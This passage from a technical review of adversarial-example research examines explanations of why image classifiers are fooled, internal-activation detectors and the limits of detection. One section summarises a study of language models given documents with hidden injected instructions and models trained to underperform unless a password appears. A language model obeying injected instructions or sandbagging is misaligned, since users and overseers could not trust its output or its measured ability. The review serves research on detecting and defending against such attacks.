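PGD found nearly the same perturbations as the formula. The cosine similarity between them, where 1 means an identical direction, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. But the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack on a linear network should match it whether or not features overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also cautions that an attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability.

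The control experiment is more convincing. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes while keeping the number of dimensions fixed steadily reduced accuracy under attack.

The same experiments suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Pairing the classes raised this to 33%. A stronger pattern of correlations forced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred. Random starting weights therefore prevent transfer only if the data allow different arrangements.

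Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They tested whether overlap between class vectors predicted how a perturbation would change the scores of classes other than its source and target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, but the low correlation means that interference in the last layer explains little about them. Overlaps in earlier layers could matter more, but Stevinson and colleagues leave most of that question to future work. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

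Superposition occurs because a layer has too few dimensions for its features, whereas the weak-connection hypothesis of Goibert and colleagues assumes that the network has more weights than it needs. Widening a network should reduce interference between features if their number stays the same, but it should also add weakly trained connections.

### Small mixtures that training adds

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, blame something that looks more like a weak connection. They assume that each input is a combination of a few features from a large set, plus noise:

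$$x=Mz+\xi .$$

The columns of $M$ are $d$ features at right angles to one another, and $z$ says how strongly each is present. Only about $k$ of its entries are not zero. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that when gradient descent trains a two-layer ReLU network on such data, many neurons end up with weights of roughly the form

$$w\approx M_j+\frac{k}{d}\sum_{j'\neq j}\pm M_{j'},$$

leaving out constants. The first term is the feature that the neuron has learned to detect. The second is a dense mixture, a tiny amount of every other feature.

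The mixture hardly affects clean inputs because each input contains few features. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=28$, each feature's share of the mixture is 0.0028, and the contributions of the 28 features in an input partly cancel. An attacker can add a little of all 10,000 features with matching signs. The mixture responds about $\sqrt d$, or 100, times as strongly to this perturbation as to a clean input of the same length. Many neurons contain similar mixtures, so their responses add up.

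Training creates the mixtures because every feature correlates at least slightly with the correct label on average, so each step of gradient descent adds a little of each. Training on clean inputs creates no pressure to remove the mixtures. In the proof, unlimited data, very long training and weight decay do not prevent them from forming. Even a network that starts with pure features acquires mixtures if it continues training on clean inputs. The mixtures depend on the data rather than the random starting weights, so the same perturbation works on independently trained networks.

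Adversarial training removes the mixtures while changing the weights only slightly. In experiments with a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under attack from 0% to over 42%, yet most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction as before adversarial training. Ordinary training had changed the weights so much that they had little in common with their starting values. These results fit the theory, but the theorem covers only two-layer networks and needs some artificial arrangements, such as thresholds that rise on a fixed schedule.

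Whether dense mixtures could be mistaken for weak connections depends on how the features are spread over the inputs. The table shows a four-input neuron that has learned one of four features, plus 0.1 of each of the other three.

| | Each feature is a single input | Each feature covers all four inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned feature | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mixture | 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05 |
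| Final weights | 1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.65, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 |

In the first case, three connections carry the whole mixture. If all the weights started near zero, these three moved least, grew least and ended up smallest, so they would count as weakly trained by every criterion Goibert and colleagues used. Removing them would make the neuron robust without affecting the feature it detects. The hypothesis would be right about which connections to remove but wrong about why, because training itself produced their small weights.

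In the second case, every connection carries part of the feature and part of the mixture, so no connection is weak and pruning cannot separate the feature from the mixture. Image features normally cover many pixels, so this case is probably closer to real networks, at least in the first layer. Retraining after pruning could also add new mixtures to the remaining connections.

### Training that converges to a fragile solution

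Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that training can produce a fragile network when a robust one of the same kind exists. They study two-layer ReLU networks whose training inputs have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly at right angles to one another. With a standard loss and very small steps, training that reaches zero loss approaches a solution, up to scale, that satisfies the conditions for an optimum of

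$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2\quad\text{such that}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example}.$$

Training favours small weights that still classify every example by a fixed margin. Vardi and colleagues show that every such solution is vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Their simplest illustration has $d$ training examples, each with a single non-zero input and its own neuron. In the robust network, every neuron has a threshold that keeps it well below activation for all examples except its own. An attacker must change an input by at least $\sqrt d/2$, or 14 for 784 inputs. In the fragile network, the weights point in the same directions but are half as large, and the thresholds are zero. This network classifies the examples just as well with smaller weights, so it is a better solution to the minimisation. However, every neuron is on the verge of activating for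 every input. An attacker can therefore reverse the answer with a perturbation of length 2.8, which slightly activates all the neurons that favour the other class.

No connection in this fragile network is under-trained. Each neuron has one non-zero weight, which detects its example, and removing the zero-weight connections would change nothing. The theorem's solutions in general have no under-trained connections, because each neuron's weight vector is a combination of training examples, with nothing left over from initialisation. The networks Melamed and colleagues studied are fragile because of weight components that training never changes, so the two results describe different causes of fragility.

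Adding or subtracting each training example according to its label produces a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify all the examples. The perturbation depends only on the data, so it also works on every other network that training might converge to. This explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks without assuming that the networks share weak connections.

The theorem concerns attacks on the training examples and requires fewer of them than the input dimension $d$. In experiments with random data, Vardi and colleagues found the same fragility with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. Widening the network from 100 to 8,000 neurons hardly affected the size of the perturbation. A surplus of weakly trained connections should have made the wide networks easier to fool, so this result is evidence against the weak-connection hypothesis in that setting.

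Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$, far lower than most practical training reaches. Haldar and colleagues, whose long training runs made image classifiers more robust, suggest that how training converges also matters. Their classifiers had to learn features with very different amounts of variation, while random data vary equally in every direction.

### Linearity and feature compression

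The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks are nearly linear, so small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the output. On this account, a weight's effect depends on its size and not on how much training changed it, so weakly trained connections have no special role. Stevinson and colleagues accept that linearity makes gradient attacks possible, but argue that interference between features determines which directions the network is sensitive to.

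According to another group of explanations, networks are vulnerable because they compress what they learn into too few directions. *Feature Averaging* (2024) proves that in a two-layer network, gradient descent tends to make each neuron respond to an average of several useful features, rather than making the network learn them separately. An attacker can then push the input in the direction opposite to that average.

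Weight decay can increase compression. When Stevinson and colleagues strengthened it in vision transformers that had no narrow layer, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between interference and the effects of attacks rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They infer that regularisation may make networks more vulnerable, but the correlation measures how attacks work, not how easily they succeed. The theory of leftover weights implies the opposite, because weight decay shrinks those weights. Both effects could occur in the same network.

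### Where the predictions differ

The explanations disagree most clearly about pruning and transfer. The predictions about pruning in the table assume that nobody retrains the network afterwards.

| Explanation | What makes the network sensitive | Removing weakly trained connections | Transfer to an independently trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak connections | Weights that training barely developed | Makes it harder to fool | Rare |
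| Fragile features | Predictive patterns that small changes reverse | Changes little | Common if both networks learn the same patterns |
| Superposition | Overlap between learned features | Helps only if it reduces the overlap | Common if both arrange features alike |
| Dense mixtures | Small additions made by training | Helps only if separate connections carry them | Common |
| Converged training | Thresholds and weights that training favours | Changes little | Common |
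| Linearity | Many small effects that add up | Helps in proportion to the weight removed | Common if both learn similar weights |

Weak connections could still be a partial cause under all these explanations. An attack uses whatever produces an error with the smallest perturbation, and one perturbation can exploit both a fragile feature and the peculiarities of a particular network. Nakkiran's results suggest that ordinary PGD examples often do this, since only about half of his $L_\infty$ examples transferred.

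The claim that weak connections are the sole cause of adversarial examples conflicts with the relabelling experiment, the fragile solutions that Vardi and colleagues describe, and the high transfer rates of ordinary attacks. Dense mixtures are the hardest rival explanation to distinguish from weak connections, because both explanations can involve the same small weights. However, dense mixtures come from the data, so different networks should share them, while connections that training left alone keep values that differ between networks.

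Researchers could use this difference in a transfer test. They would train several networks from different starting weights and rank each network's connections by how far training moved them. Every pixel feeds both weakly trained and well-trained connections, so while searching for a perturbation, they would hold the signals in all but the weakly trained connections at their values for the clean image. They would keep the perturbations that also fool the network when it runs normally and try them on the other networks. As a control, they would repeat the search with a group of better-trained connections, matched as in the pruning test, using perturbations of the same size.

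If the attacks through weak connections fool the first network but rarely transfer to other networks, and the control attacks transfer much more often, the weak connections are a source of vulnerability specific to each network. If both kinds transfer equally often, the supposedly weak connections probably carry something learned from the data, such as fragile features or dense mixtures. If the attacks through weak connections rarely fool even the first network, those connections are too weak to cause errors by themselves.

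## Detectors that read other internal signals

Goibert and colleagues report that attacks are easier to detect from weakly trained connections than from random or well-optimised ones. Weak connections could therefore be useful for detection even if they don't cause the errors. But many other detectors use no information about how training changed the weights. They measure distances between activations, compare successive layers, or turn the whole computation into a graph. If these methods detect attacks equally well, weak connections have no particular advantage for detection.

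### Three older scores

Three scores from 2017 and 2018 have long been standard detectors. Each compares an input's activations in some layer, written $\phi(x)$, with those of clean images.

Feinman and colleagues (2017) used kernel density, which measures how crowded the region around an input is. If the network assigns $x$ to class $t$, and $X_t$ is the set of training images in that class, the density is

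$$KD(x)=\frac{1}{|X_t|}\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

An ordinary aeroplane photograph has activations close to those of many other aeroplane photographs, so its density is high. An altered deer photograph that the network classifies as an aeroplane may have fewer activations near its own, and a detector can flag it by its low density.

Ma and colleagues (2018) used local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). If $r_i$ is the distance from $\phi(x)$ to its $i$-th nearest clean neighbour, the estimate from $k$ neighbours is

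$$LID(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{r_i}{r_k}\right)^{-1}.$$

The formula works because volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by about a thousand in ten dimensions, so in high dimensions the nearest neighbours are all at nearly the same distance. Four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give an estimated dimension of 1.7, while distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4 give 12.5. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have higher estimates because a perturbation can push an input away from the data in many directions.

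Lee and colleagues (2018) used the Mahalanobis distance. As *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes it, the method fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class in each layer, using clean training images. The classes have different means $\mu_c$ but share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations vary and how they vary together. The score is the distance to the nearest class, which in squared form is

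$$M(x)=\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance gives more weight to activations that normally vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have standard deviations of 5 and 0.1. If an attack shifts both by 0.5, the first adds $(0.5/5)^2=0.01$ to the score and the second adds $(0.5/0.1)^2=25$.

This may also be why weak connections are informative, since a slight disturbance stands out against small, steady signals. The Mahalanobis distance identifies steady signals directly from clean data, regardless of how the weights behind them were trained.

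Recent comparisons do not rank the detectors consistently. In Goibert and colleagues' tests on images of house numbers, LID beat the Mahalanobis distance, and their own detector beat both. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) compared a new distance-based score with LID and the Mahalanobis distance. On CIFAR-100, the new score did worse than the standard Mahalanobis distance at detecting Carlini and Wagner's attack and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest class boundary. The suggested reason is that covariance is hard to estimate reliably with many dimensions and many classes.

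*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a simpler test than the Mahalanobis distance, which adds random noise to an image and checks how the network's confidence changes. On medical scans, the Mahalanobis distance was less accurate than this test and flagged more clean images, both on two convolutional networks and on a vision transformer. The comparison was uneven because, to save computation, the Mahalanobis detector used only one layer of the transformer but three layers of each convolutional network. *AEGIS* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that LID and the Mahalanobis distance often perform worse on deeper networks and more complex data.

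### A graph of the whole computation

*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that, like the one based on weak connections, turns each input's passage through the network into a graph. The nodes are the channels of convolutional layers and the neurons of fully connected ones. Each node stores the mean, length and sparsity of its activation, and the detector drops nodes whose activation falls below a threshold. An edge joins two nodes if one contributes to the other, and carries the trained weight between them. The graph includes both strong and weak connections.

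A supervised graph neural network then classifies the graph. In each of three rounds, every node updates its description using the average of its neighbours' descriptions. The network then averages the final descriptions over all nodes and converts the result into a probability that the input is adversarial.

The main test applied six attacks, three white-box and three black-box, to a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each attack, the detector was trained on 800 clean and 800 adversarial graphs and tested on 200 of each. When the training and test attacks were the same, the AUC was between 0.994 and 1.000. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector detected between 89% and 99% of the adversarial images. A single detector trained on all six attacks had an AUC of 1.000 against each.

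These scores are hard to interpret because the perturbations were so large. Ben Hmida and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, nearly ten times the usual limit of 8/255. They describe this as a stress test for their method, but larger perturbations are normally easier to detect. A simple check of the pixels might also flag such images, but the only other detector in the comparison was also based on graphs.

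The test sets are also too small to measure low false positive rates precisely. If a threshold flags two of 200 clean graphs (one per image), the measured rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.1% and 3.6%. An operator who scans a million images a day could therefore face anywhere from about 1,000 to 36,000 false alarms a day.

Ben Hmida and colleagues regard transfer between kinds of attack as their strongest evidence. A detector trained only on white-box attacks had an AUC of at least 0.997 on black-box ones, and one trained only on black-box attacks did about as well on white-box ones. All the reported figures are consistent with a test of only 30 adversarial and 30 clean images per attack. For example, the lowest detection rate is 93.33%, or 28 out of 30. A test with so few clean images cannot measure a 1% false positive rate, because a single false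 alarm is 3.3%.

They also compare their detector with CIGA, an earlier graph-based detector that traces the nodes that matter most for a prediction, much like the effective paths described earlier. CIGA caught 90.1% of PGD examples, while the new detector scored 99.75%. Some of that gap probably comes from training data, since the new detector trained on PGD examples and CIGA learned only from clean inputs.

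It is also unclear whether the graph helps. The trained weights on the edges are the same for every image, so differences between images must come from the activations and from which nodes pass the threshold. The graphs for FGSM, PGD and the black-box Square attack each averaged 2,330 nodes, and their average numbers of edges differed by less than 0.2%. The detector may therefore depend mostly on the three activation statistics stored at each node. Ben Hmida and colleagues leave to future work the experiment that would separate the contributions of the graph and the statistics.

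The paper gives two incompatible computing times. One passage gives 15 to 25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, while the table of measurements lists 16 to 21 seconds, about a thousand times as long. The longer times are probably correct, because the discussion refers to tens of seconds for mid-sized models and recommends the method for offline audits. Each graph also takes up about 5.3 megabytes.

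The method also perfectly separated clean inputs from altered ones on two malware classifiers, though it was tested with only one attack on each. These classifiers take numbers that describe a program's behaviour as input, so this kind of internal signal is not limited to images.

### Clusters in successive layers

A much simpler detector uses one average per class and layer. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, start from the observation that a trained network gathers images of the same class into tighter clusters from layer to layer. They average the activations of each class's training images in every block of layers and scale each average to length 1. A new image gets a similarity score for every class,

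$$S_c(x)=\sum_l \omega_l\cos\big(h^l(x),\mu_c^l\big),$$

where $h^l(x)$ is the image's activation vector in block $l$, $\mu_c^l$ is the class average, and $\omega_l$ is the weight of the block. The detector takes the highest score over all classes and flags the image if that score is too low. A clean image should stay close to one class throughout, while an adversarial image starts near its original class and ends near another, so it matches neither well.

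Sun and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, at ε = 8/255. They report detection rates of 80.3% for a ResNet-20 and 82.8% for a ResNet-18. They say the method needs no prior information about attacks, but they chose the threshold that best separated clean from adversarial images.

The paper doesn't report a false positive rate, but another of its experiments puts a lower limit on it. In that experiment, the original network classified the images the detector accepted, and the middle layers classified the images it flagged. On clean images, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 82.8% for the ResNet-20 and from 92.2% to 80.0% for the ResNet-18. Only flagged images could get a different answer, so the detector must have flagged at least 9% of clean images in the first network and 12% in the second. Even these rates would be too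 high for most operators, and the true rates are probably higher, since the middle layers would have classified some of the flagged images correctly.

The same experiment offers some evidence about how attacks work. Classifying flagged images with only the middle layers raised the ResNet-20's accuracy on adversarial images from 4.9% to 44.2%. The original class was often still the closest halfway through the network, as the traced routes also suggested. The attack did not target these layers, so the gain may not survive an attack that does.

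### Changes between layers

Arunan (2026), in *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, looked for errors in the way activations change from one layer to the next. Each layer's activations are treated as a signal, like a sound recording, and broken down into frequencies. The proposed warning sign is spectral drift,

$$D_k=\|\mathcal F(A_k)-\mathcal F(A_{k+1})\|_2,$$

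where $A_k$ holds the activations at one measuring point and $\mathcal F$ is a Fourier transform applied to short stretches of the signal. The idea is that a correct prediction develops smoothly, while an error involves abrupt changes.

The difference is small. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50's average drift was 6.86 for correct predictions and 6.99 for incorrect ones, with standard deviations of about 1. With 10,000 test images, that gap is statistically significant. But if both groups have roughly bell-shaped distributions, drift alone would give an AUC of only about 0.54.

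The full detector uses more than drift. At each of five points in the network, it computes 112 numbers that summarise the frequencies, patterns at several scales, and basic statistics such as the variance. A recurrent network then processes the points in sequence and estimates the probability of an error. It trained first on ordinary misclassified images, then on rotated, shifted and noisy ones, and finally on FGSM and PGD examples.

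The final test measured how well the detector recognised ordinary misclassifications, with no attacks involved. The average AUC over three training runs was 0.79, but the individual runs scored 0.50, 0.91 and 0.96, so one of them did no better than chance. In the run that scored 0.91, removing the Fourier features raised the score to 0.96, although the two versions trained for different lengths of time. On a ResNet-18, the method scored 0.52.

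Even the good runs are doubtful, for two reasons. The misclassified images for training and testing both came from the validation set, and Arunan describes no split between them, so the detector may have been tested on images it was trained on. The baselines are also suspiciously weak. The network's own confidence had an AUC of 0.505, although image classifiers are normally much less confident when they are wrong, and the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.327, well below chance. Until somebody repeats the experiment with separate data, it provides little evidence that frequencies can be used to detect errors, and none about how well they can be used to detect attacks.

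### Signatures used only in training

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, used internal signals to train a detector that does not need them afterwards. Their detector is a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the classifier. For each input, the suspicion score is

$$A(x)=1-\pi_\phi(\hat y\mid x),$$

where $\hat y$ is the classifier's answer and $\pi_\phi$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to it. If the classifier answers "aeroplane" and the verifier gives that class a probability of 0.1, the suspicion score is 0.9.

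The internal signals are called activation signatures. For each class, Vashagh and Razavi-Far pick up to 256 late-layer activations that best separate real members of the class from adversarial images aimed at it. They record the median and normal spread of each activation on clean images. During training, they look for perturbed images $u$ that minimise

$$\ell(f(u),r)-\ell(g(u),y)+0.05\,G(u,r),$$

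where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $f$ is the classifier, $g$ is the verifier, $y$ is the correct class and $r$ is the wrong class that the attack aims for. The term $G$ measures how poorly the activations match the signature of class $r$. The search therefore favours images that fool the classifier, confuse the verifier and look normal inside the network. The verifier then learns to give these images their correct labels.

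The tests used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, a dataset of house numbers, and STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. All the attacks took the verifier into account. With pixel changes limited to 8/255, the verifier's AUC was between 0.79 and 0.81 on all three datasets. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught between 22% and 29% of the successful attacks.

The signatures did not help detection, though they slightly improved accuracy on clean images. Removing them raised the AUC under PGD from 0.79 to 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.81 to 0.86 on house numbers. Nearly all of the verifier's success came from training on attacks. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed that training, the AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01.

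The verifier did much worse against an $L_2$ attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner. The AUC was 0.65 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on house numbers, and at 1% false positives the verifier caught fewer than 2% of attacks on either. The AUC was higher on STL-10, at 0.88. Image size may explain the difference. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 8/255 gives an $L_2$ size of 1.7, and the attack's limit of 3.0 allowed much larger perturbations. STL-10 images measure 96 by 96 pixels. If the researchers kept them at that size, as the longer processing time suggests, the same change to each value gives an $L_2$ size of 5.2, and the limit of 3.0 allowed only smaller perturbations.

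### Moving a detector to another network

An internal-signal detector learns the signals of one network, so engineers who replace the classifier normally have to train a new detector. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested whether they could reuse the old one.

The detector reduces each image to four nodes, one for each of four stages in the network. For each node, it averages every channel over all positions in the image and converts the result into a list of 128 numbers. The links between nodes depend on how similar their lists are. After the nodes exchange information twice, a small network computes the suspicion score. The detector is trained on clean images and PGD examples with ε = 8/255.

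The tests covered CIFAR-10, house numbers and STL-10. Two of the moves were between ResNets of different depths, and the third was from a ResNet-18 to a MobileNetV2, a convolutional network of a different design. The table shows the AUC under four attacks that target both the detector and the classifier, averaged over the attacks, datasets and amounts of training data.

| Move | Old detector, unchanged | New detector, trained from scratch | Old detector, adapted |
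|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| All moves | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The unchanged detector failed, as expected, because channel 17 in one network does not correspond to channel 17 in another. Its AUCs were below the value of about 0.5 that meaningless scores would produce, probably because the attacks also lower the suspicion score, making adversarial images look more normal than clean ones.

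To adapt the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far kept the part that processes the nodes and trained only the part that creates them. They also ran the old network on every image and used its nodes to correct those of the new network:

$$\tilde v_i^t=v_i^t+0.1\tanh\big(R_i([v_i^t,v_i^s])\big).$$

Here $v_i^t$ is the node from the new network, $v_i^s$ is the matching node from the old one, and $R_i$ is a small trained network. Tanh keeps each correction between −0.1 and 0.1.

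Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that knowledge about detecting attacks can transfer between networks. But the old detector without the corrections had an AUC of 0.82, lower than that of a detector trained from scratch. Detection improved only when the detector could also use the old network's activations. An attack on the MobileNetV2 may disturb a ResNet differently, so access to a second network could help even if no knowledge transfers. To separate the two effects, they would need to give a detector trained from scratch access to the second network too.

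The adapted detector also needs enough data to outperform one trained from scratch. With only 1% of the new training data, the adapted detector scored 0.76 and the one trained from scratch scored 0.79. On STL-10, which has fewer labelled images, the adapted detector did better only with at least 25% of the training data.

The detector's design bears more on the question of weak connections than its transfer does. The detector reads four averaged summaries of a network, which contain no record of individual connections. Even detectors trained from scratch on these summaries reached an AUC of 0.84 against attacks designed to evade them, so fairly good detection evidently doesn't require measuring weak connections.

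### Language and multimodal models

Researchers have also applied topological methods to large language models, where the attacks are different. Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025), in *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, studied six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, the models processed documents with hidden instructions, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. In another, the researchers trained two of the models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password.

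Fay and colleagues built each cloud of points from the last-token activations of 4,096 inputs. Persistent homology connects every pair of points closer than a certain distance, then gradually raises that distance and tracks the connected components and loops. For each layer, they analysed 64 clouds of normal inputs and 64 of adversarial ones, and summarised each cloud in 41 numbers.

In most models and layers, the adversarial clouds were more spread out and had fewer loops, but those loops lasted longer. The researchers call this pattern topological compression. A simple classifier separated the two kinds of cloud perfectly in every model and layer.

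A method that separates clouds perfectly may still detect single attacks poorly. Averaging over 4,096 inputs reduces random variation by a factor of 64, so a difference far too small to detect in one input can separate whole clouds. The training and test clouds also almost certainly share many inputs, because drawing 64 clouds of one kind takes 262,144 inputs and the dataset has only a little over 62,000 in total.

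Simpler methods did nearly as well on the harder task of classifying single inputs. In Mistral 7B, one of the six models, three linear classifiers were 87% to 99.5% accurate in the first layer and at least 99.5% from layer 8 onwards. Fay and colleagues acknowledge this and present topology mainly as a way to describe what changes inside a model.

They also developed an analysis of single inputs. For two neighbouring layers, each neuron becomes a point whose coordinates are its activations in those layers. Most points lie near a diagonal line because activations change little from one layer to the next, and loops appear where some neurons depart from it. On average, normal inputs produced more complex patterns than adversarial ones in early layers and less complex patterns in later layers, and the two diverged strongly around layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled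 the neurons, so it depends on which neurons are paired. They compared averages over 1,000 inputs of each kind and did not test the patterns as a detector.

A hidden instruction is meaningful text that gives the model another task. Unlike a small adversarial perturbation, it has no size limit, and a person who saw it would usually recognise it. The model's activations should differ because it has processed a different request, whereas an adversarial photograph still shows the same object as the original. Success in detecting prompt injection is therefore weak evidence that topology can reveal small perturbations.

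The same applies to FlowGuard, a detector for models that handle both text and images, described in *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (2026). FlowGuard compares what a model predicts from the text, from the image and from both together. In some attacks, the text and the image are harmless separately but harmful in combination. Combining them makes the model less certain, whereas combining ordinary inputs makes it more certain.

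*Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025) is closer to the original problem. It studies attacks against CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. Adversarial perturbations scatter the pictures' features and move them away from those of the matching text. The proposed defence moves the features back and does not flag the image, but the distance between the picture and text features could in principle serve as a warning signal.

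### New conditions

Recent detectors for images face quite different tests, so their scores cannot be ranked directly.

| Signal | Networks | Perturbation limit in the test | Attacks aimed at the detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of the computation | ResNet-20 | 0.3 | No | AUC 0.99–1.00 |
| Similarity to class averages | ResNet-18, ResNet-20 | 8/255 | No | 80–83% of attacks caught, at least 9–12% false alarms |
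| Verifier's agreement | ResNet-18 | 8/255 | Yes | AUC 0.79–0.81 |
| Four stage summaries, adapted | ResNets, MobileNetV2 | 8/255 | Yes | AUC 0.88 |

The highest score, an AUC of 0.994, comes from the test with the largest perturbations, which had a limit of 0.3. If the gap between clean and adversarial scores shrank in proportion to the perturbation, the AUC would fall to about 0.6 at 8/255. The real drop would probably be smaller, because any successful attack has to change the last layers enough to alter the answer. Still, a test at 0.3 doesn't show how well the detector works at ordinary perturbation sizes.

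Transfer to new attacks looks better, at least when the kind of perturbation stays the same. The graph-based detector recognised black-box attacks after training on white-box ones, although the test was very small. The verifier trained only on PGD and did equally well against AutoPGD and a refined version of AutoAttack. But these attacks search for perturbations in different ways under the same limit on the change to each pixel, and performance on the two sets of small images fell sharply when the limit changed to the $L_2$ norm.

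There is little evidence on larger problems. All the detectors in the table were tested on at most ten classes, while the weak-connection detector performed close to chance against two of three attacks on CIFAR-100. The image tests of all four used only convolutional networks. Transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, so a detector that averages channels or follows filters needs a new design. The Mahalanobis distance works on a vision transformer, but the medical study suggests that using all the transformer's layers can take too much computation.

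A signal may also show that an image is unsual without showing that someone attacked it. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) reports a case on CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, about 12 in the $L_2$ norm. At a false positive rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis distance flagged every altered image when the attacker ignored the detector, while two scores based on the network's output flagged none. The distance also flagged these images more reliably than images from different sources. It therefore responds strongly to departures from the training data, but these can come from an attacker, a damaged camera or a new kind of object.

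The detectors in the table were not tested on random noise of the same size as the attack or on clean images from another source, so their scores do not show whether the signals are specific to adversarial inputs. This is also unknown for weak connections. Specificity may not matter to an operator who wants to set aside any unreliable image, but it does matter when researchers use detection to explain adversarial examples.

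A direct test of whether weak training makes connections useful for detection would run several detectors on the same network, with the same images and attacks, and train all of them only on clean inputs. One detector would use the weakly trained connections. Another would use an equal number of connections from the same layers, chosen because their signals vary least on clean images, regardless of how much they were trained. If the two performed equally well, steady signals, rather than weak training, would explain why the weak connections work. The test would also include images with random noise as a control.

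## How detectors fare against informed attackers and rare attacks

Most AUCs reported for internal-signal detectors come from fixed sets of adversarial images, which researchers made by attacking the classifier and ignoring the detector. These AUCs measure average performance over such images, but a real attacker can choose which image to use. Suppose a detector flags 99% of the perturbations that would fool the classifier on a certain photograph. It would score very well on a random sample of them, but an attacker needs only one of the remaining 1%, and can search for it if they know how the detector works.

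Many published detectors lost most of their effectiveness against attackers who knew about them, as Tramèr (2021) notes in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*. A claim that a detector is secure therefore has to hold against an informed attacker, who may use any perturbation within ε and succeeds if an image both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

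Tramèr proved that meeting this standard is almost as hard as building a classifier that resists attacks without rejecting anything. Treat the detector and the classifier as one system $f$, which either names a class or rejects the input, written $\bot$. The system is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$ with the correct label $y$ if

$$f(x)=y\quad\text{and}\quad f(\hat x)\in\{y,\bot\}\ \text{ for every }\hat x\text{ with } d(x,\hat x)\le\varepsilon .$$

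The system must either reject an altered image or classify it correctly. It must also accept the clean image, so it cannot succeed by rejecting every image.

Tramèr uses $f$ to build a classifier $g$ that always gives an answer. If $f$ accepts the input $\hat x$, $g$ returns the label $f$ gives it. If $f$ rejects it, $g$ searches all the points within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $f$ accepts, and returns the label $f$ gives that point. If there is none, $g$ guesses.

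This classifier is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$ on every image where $f$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$. To see why, take any $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of such an image $x$. The search cannot come up empty, because $x$ itself is within range and $f$ accepts it. Let $x'$ be the accepted point that $g$ uses, which may be $\hat x$ itself. By the triangle inequality,

$$d(x,x')\le d(x,\hat x)+d(\hat x,x')\le\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}=\varepsilon .$$

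Since $f$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$, every point it accepts within that distance of $x$ has the label $y$. So $g$ returns $y$, which completes the proof.

If a system is robust on 80% of images at 8/255, for example, the new classifier gets at least 80% right under any attack of up to 4/255. It is also at least as accurate on clean images, because it copies every answer $f$ gives. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

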